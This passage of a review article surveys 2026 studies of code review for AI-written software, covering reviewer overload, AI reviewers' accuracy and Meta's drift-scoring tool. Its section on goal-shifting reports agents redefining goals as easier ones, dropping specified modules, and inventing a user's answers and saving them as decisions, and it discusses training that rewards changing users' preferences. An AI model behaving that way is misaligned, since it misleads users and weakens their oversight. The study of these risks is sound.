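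For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large software company, most of them with heavy review loads. They then surveyed 2,590 others in July and August 2026. Respondents who had worked at that company or elsewhere before AI assistants wrote code compared how often they met certain problems then and now. In each row, the remaining respondents saw no change.

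| Problem in review | More often now | Less often now |
|---|---|---|
| The pull request was too large | 60% | 13% |
| The author couldn't explain or justify a change | 49% | 26% |
| The review was less thorough than the reviewer wanted | 47% | 19% |
| The code was subtly incorrect | 40% | 26% |
| Evidence of testing was missing | 34% | 34% |
| The description lacked necessary context | 20% | 47% |

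Written descriptions of code changes have improved, but developers are less able to explain their own changes. Assistants probably write many of the descriptions now, although Newman and colleagues didn't test this. One interviewee said that developers answer questions with "AI just did this and I left it like that." If the developer can't explain why the code changed, the reviewer depends on the assistant's account being accurate.

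Among respondents, 71% said their reviews had shifted towards design and intent, while 14% disagreed. That may be a good use of people's time if software catches the small faults, but some interviewees had stopped reading closely because they had too much to read.

All of these figures are based on recollection, and the survey had a response rate of 9%. Interviewees and survey respondents also disagreed on some points. For example, interviewees complained that authors mishandled their comments, but survey respondents said this happened less often than before. Newman and colleagues suggest that the problem may mainly affect the people who review the most.

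*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) uses practitioners' public writing to look for reasons why review might suffer. The researchers collected 38,709 articles and Reddit threads and used a language model to label the claims in a random sample of 3,100. They then used these labels to map 26 factors and 67 relationships between them.

Some of the relationships that Agarwal and colleagues propose form a loop. Agents produce more code than reviewers can read, so reviewers skim. Polished code makes skimming easier because it looks as if someone competent had thought about it. Reviewers who skim don't learn how the program works, so they are worse at judging the next change. Agarwal and colleagues offer this as a theory to test. The relationships are based on what practitioners believe, and the sources include companies with products to sell and possibly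 text that language models wrote.

Gəruslu (2026), in *Human Oversight and Overload*, separates the work of checking and repairing AI output from the mental strain of choosing among many suggestions. The distinction is useful because a shorter diff reduces the checking and repair work, but a stream of alternatives can still cause strain. However, the column draws on only eight sources from summer 2025, of which seven are practitioners' opinions and only two discuss mental overload. Its graph of productivity against hidden costs is illustrative and contains no data.

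### Do reviewers become less careful?

Records of what reviewers did are better evidence than their opinions, but harder to interpret. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) covers 11,429 reviews over seven months of 2025 by 400 people on GitHub, each of whom had reviewed at least ten pull requests from coding agents. Reviewers' approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of their reviews to 36.8% in the later half. They left 1.01 comments on specific lines per review in the first tenth of their reviews and 0.79 in the last tenth.

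Approval of human-written pull requests in the same projects fell over the same period, so reviewers hadn't become more lenient in general. Yu and colleagues therefore favour habituation as the explanation, in which people stop looking closely after a run of good experiences.

But better code would produce the same pattern. The agents received updates during 2025, and the researchers had no measure of the quality of the agents' code. The drop in comments is also ambiguous, since reviewers have less to say about a good change. Yu and colleagues also found that approval rose with a reviewer's experience rather than with the date. But each reviewer gained experience as time passed, and with a median of 17 reviews per person, the two effects are hard to separate statistically.

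A follow-up, *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), reports the same trend, but it used the same data, so it isn't independent confirmation. It also looked for signs of declining effort in the wording of comments, but half of the comments had 11 words or fewer, which leaves little to analyse.

Agarwal and colleagues' own GitHub data, however, suggest that human review has become more common. In mid-2025, more than half of the agent-written pull requests that projects accepted had received no human review. By early 2026, that share had fallen to about 14%, the same as for human-written ones. Both findings could be true if more changes are getting reviewed but the average review has become less demanding. Agarwal and colleagues counted whether anyone reviewed a change, while Yu and colleagues looked at what reviewers decided.

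In 40.1% of agent-written pull requests, only the developer who had started the agent reviewed the code. That person knows best what they asked for, but may also share the agent's wrong assumptions. Agarwal and colleagues' data show agents' work getting more independent review than people's if these reviews count as independent, and less if they don't.

Neither study measured how many faults the reviewers missed. Researchers could test whether people become careless by planting known faults in agents' pull requests and checking whether the same reviewers catch fewer over time.

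### Can another model do the reviewing?

In Newman and colleagues' survey, 82% of reviewers had used AI to help with reviews. 78% thought it improved the quality of their reviews, while 4% thought it made them worse. Yet people who used it reported slightly more difficulty keeping up with the volume, perhaps because overloaded reviewers are the ones who turn to AI. After relying on it, 46% worried at least half the time that their own review was insufficient.

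In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) tested AI reviewers without human help. They chose 90 patches that agents had written for Django, a web framework. All 90 passed the original tests from SWE-bench Verified, but the researchers classified 55 as wrong, mostly because they failed a stricter set of tests. The reviewers could read the project and run code, and had to accept or reject each patch. The researchers varied the *effort* setting, which controls how much work a model does before answering.

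| Reviewer | Wrong patches accepted, low effort | Wrong patches accepted, high effort | Correct patches rejected, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67% | 45% | 6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 65% | 49% | 9% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 78% | 51% | 11% |

More effort helped, and the reviewers seldom rejected good work. But how much protection does this give? Among Django patches that pass the original tests, the stricter tests reject about 16.7%. If Opus 5.5 reviewed such a mixture at high effort, the share of accepted patches that were correct would be

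(0.833 × 0.943) / (0.833 × 0.943 + 0.167 × 0.455) ≈ 0.91,

where 0.943 is the chance that it accepts a correct patch and 0.455 the chance that it accepts a wrong one. The share of wrong patches falls from 16.7% to about 9%. That is worth having at 12 cents a review, but about one accepted patch in eleven would still be wrong.

The true figure may be better, because some of the acceptances may have been reasonable. A model judged that for 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the original request may not have required what the stricter test checked. Shen and colleagues also studied only one well-known project, Django, and Opus 5.5 could reproduce much of its official fixes from memory. It accepted more of the wrong patches when it relied on memory, although those patches may have been harder to judge. Two of the researchers work for Trust My Bot, which makes a harness with this kind of reviewer.

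Having the same model review the patches again probably wouldn't catch many more faults. When Opus 5.5 reviewed 20 of them a second time, it gave the same verdict on all 20.

A different model may not help if the necessary information is missing. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes small experiments with one planted bug in each of five Python functions. Detection rates for the bugs ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on how much unwritten knowledge of the subject each one required. One function used the wrong method to estimate rates between known values. In all five reviews of it, the AI objected to something else and declared the method correct. A panel of four reviewing tools, built on models from three companies, had the same range of detection rates. A reviewer that sees only the expense tracker's diff and the latest request would likewise have no reason to object to a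 new library.

### Reviewing the instructions themselves

An agent context file contains the rules the user wants the agent to follow, so a bad edit to it can affect all later work. Yet reviewers often overlook these files. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) examined 2,870 pull requests that changed a context file. In 71.9% of them, neither a person nor an AI reviewer raised a substantive point about the file. In 949 cases, reviewers commented only on other parts of the pull request. Tests can't replace this review, because no test can decide whether a rule is necessary or up to date.

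The researchers then asked three agents to review 446 of the pull requests with access to the whole project. People had raised 1,912 valid concerns about the files. Codex with GPT-5.5 found 1.3% of them, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 3.2%, and OpenCode with DeepSeek-V4-Pro found 3.9%. Together they found 6.9%.

The agents did slightly better on claims they could check against the project, such as a command that wouldn't run. They found only one of the 146 concerns that a rule was too trivial to include, and none of the 38 about things that had never existed. In one of those 38, a maintainer pointed out that a file mentioned a `public` directory the project didn't have.

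These scores are so low partly because the test was strict. An agent received credit only if it raised the same concern as the human reviewer, and a third of those concerns were that something was missing from the file. A second human reviewer might have noticed different omissions, but Yang and colleagues didn't measure how often human reviewers agree. Codex's reviews were also often cursory, with nearly a third shorter than 600 characters.

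The result doesn't carry over to ordinary code either. Yang and colleagues cite a code review benchmark in which single tools recovered 20% to 32% of the concerns raised by human reviewers, and four tools together recovered 41.5%. So an AI reviewer is more useful for the parser than for the file that contains "no new libraries". The tracker's owner could sensibly let a model check the code first but personally read every change to the rules, because the rules are short and the owner knows things about them that no model can look up.

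### Showing people where to look

If people can't read every line and AI reviewers miss too much, a tool could tell people which lines to read. Maddila, Rashik and colleagues (2026), in *From Code Review to Code Critique*, describe a system for this at Meta, called ARCTIC. It works in three steps:

1. A model reads the developer's conversation with the agent, along with plans and task descriptions, and lists what the developer wanted. It doesn't see the code.
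2. The system describes the code changes without consulting the conversation, then compares this description with the list. The result is a *drift* score from 0 to 100, which rises if the agent ignored instructions or made risky changes that nobody requested.
3. A reviewer model ranks the places in the diff that most need a person's attention.

The drift score rightly measures whether the program matches what the user asked for. When scores were grouped into five bands, it fell into the same band as a person's score on 64% of 118 changes. It was accurate for very good and very bad matches, but not for those in between. It also depends on the model first listing the user's goals correctly. If the owner of the tracker switched from CSV to JSON and the model still lists CSV as a goal, a correct change will look like drift.

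The ranking is much less reliable. Among 208 changes with a known problem, at least one of the five highlighted places matched a real defect in only 9.8%. That is better than the 3.0% for Meta's earlier AI reviewer, but a person who read only the highlighted places would usually miss the problem. Reviewers can use such a list to decide where to start reading, but it doesn't justify skipping the rest.

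Meta still allows some authors to release a change before a colleague has reviewed it if these signals look good. Maddila and colleagues attribute no defects to these changes, but developers later reversed 0.33% of them, compared with 0.17% of ordinary changes. Only 78 authors a week completed this process in late spring 2026, so the difference could be chance. Authors who saw their drift score reduced it between versions by 5.76 points more than others did, but they had chosen to use the new interface and may already have been more careful.

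### A partner that can change the goal

All of these checks compare the program with what the user wants, which is a problem when the assistant helps decide what that is. Dutta and colleagues want the person and the assistant to develop the goal together, but concede that this "opens the door to manipulation by the agent".

If training rewards an assistant for the user's satisfaction at the end of the work, the assistant can earn the reward by writing a better program or by changing what the user wants. Suppose the owner of the tracker asks for years that start in April, and the assistant keeps getting them wrong. By the owner's original request, a program with calendar years would deserve two points out of ten. If the assistant explains that calendar years are standard practice and the owner gives in, the owner might now give the same program eight. This can happen without the assistant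 planning to manipulate anyone, because training can reinforce whatever happened to raise the score. Dutta and colleagues cite Carroll and colleagues (2024), who argue that methods that treat preferences as fixed can reward this kind of influence, and that there may be no simple solution.

People change their minds for good reasons, so holding the assistant to the owner's original wishes wouldn't work. For example, an assistant gives the owner useful information when it points out that their bank issues statements by calendar year. But the owner needs to know that the goal has changed, and the reason for the change needs to be true.

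So far the evidence is limited to individual cases. Dutta and colleagues mention models that failed at a goal and redefined it as an easier one. Their own HAI-Co2 stored preferences the user had never expressed and dropped a module from the chosen specification. More seriously, Transluce's agent invented a user's answers and saved them as decisions. In each case the AI changed the standard for judging later work, though none of the cases shows an assistant steering someone on purpose.

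Dutta and colleagues propose that the user's preferences should always prevail over the assistant's. A separate monitor could warn the user about changes to the goal, and further training could teach the assistant to announce them. They didn't build or test these safeguards, and a monitor would need its own correct account of the goal. A simpler precaution is to keep the requirements in a file under version control, so that any change to the goal produces a short, separate diff that the owner can read even if they can't follow the code.

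### How closely do people need to stay involved?

Despite this risk, Dutta and colleagues think step-by-step cooperation makes AI easier to oversee. If an agent returns with a finished program, the person had no chance to correct an early decision that rested on a wrong assumption. Someone who took part in each step can correct it, and will also understand why the program has the parts it has.

In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus (2026) argues that people should stop reviewing most changes. Monperrus says human reviewers can't keep pace with the amount of code agents write, and that they approve whatever looks right and passes the tests, which gives a false sense of safety. The paper proposes that independent agents review routine changes and that people step in when an agent is uncertain or the risk is high. The security company StrongDM has gone further. In *Software Factories And The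 Agentic Moment*, its chief technology officer, McCarthy (2026), describes agents that work from specifications and test scenarios under the rule "Code must not be reviewed by humans". Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) objects that this approach upsets the usual way of assigning responsibility for software, and that existing regulation isn't ready for it.

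The two positions are closer than they sound. Dutta and colleagues exempt simple problems and those with a full, machine-checkable specification. Monperrus keeps people involved in new designs, regulated code and changes that depend on requirements the agents don't have. The tracker's owner is still discovering what they want, so many of their changes depend on such requirements. The fix for the March bug doesn't, and a good test would make it less important to read that fix closely.

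For everything in between, supporters of step-by-step work need to show that people who take part notice more. Being present isn't enough, since some reviewers approve changes without reading them. The students who compared HAI-Co2 with plain GPT-4 Turbo only read sessions that others had produced, so that comparison didn't test this. A direct test would plant the same wrong assumption early in two projects. One group of developers would build the program in steps with an assistant, and the other would receive it finished. Researchers could then compare how many people in each group noticed the mistake, how much time they lost to it, and whether they could still explain the program a month later.

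Supporters of automated review need to show that agents and tests together miss no more faults than human reviewers do on the same changes. Monperrus presents no new data and relies partly on how many coding problems agents can solve, which doesn't measure how many faults they notice in someone else's solution. Shen and colleagues' test, in which 45% of wrong patches were accepted, included no human reviewers for comparison, and Monperrus cites earlier research that people also seldom find deep faults in review. A fair comparison would have to include requirements that the user stated long ago or never wrote down. It would also sometimes have to use the same model as author and reviewer, because a reviewer that shares the author's blind spots may approve the author's mistakes. Monperrus proposes using specialised reviewing models to catch security faults that such blind spots would hide,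 but acknowledges that nobody has fully solved the separate problem of attackers hiding instructions to the reviewer in the code.
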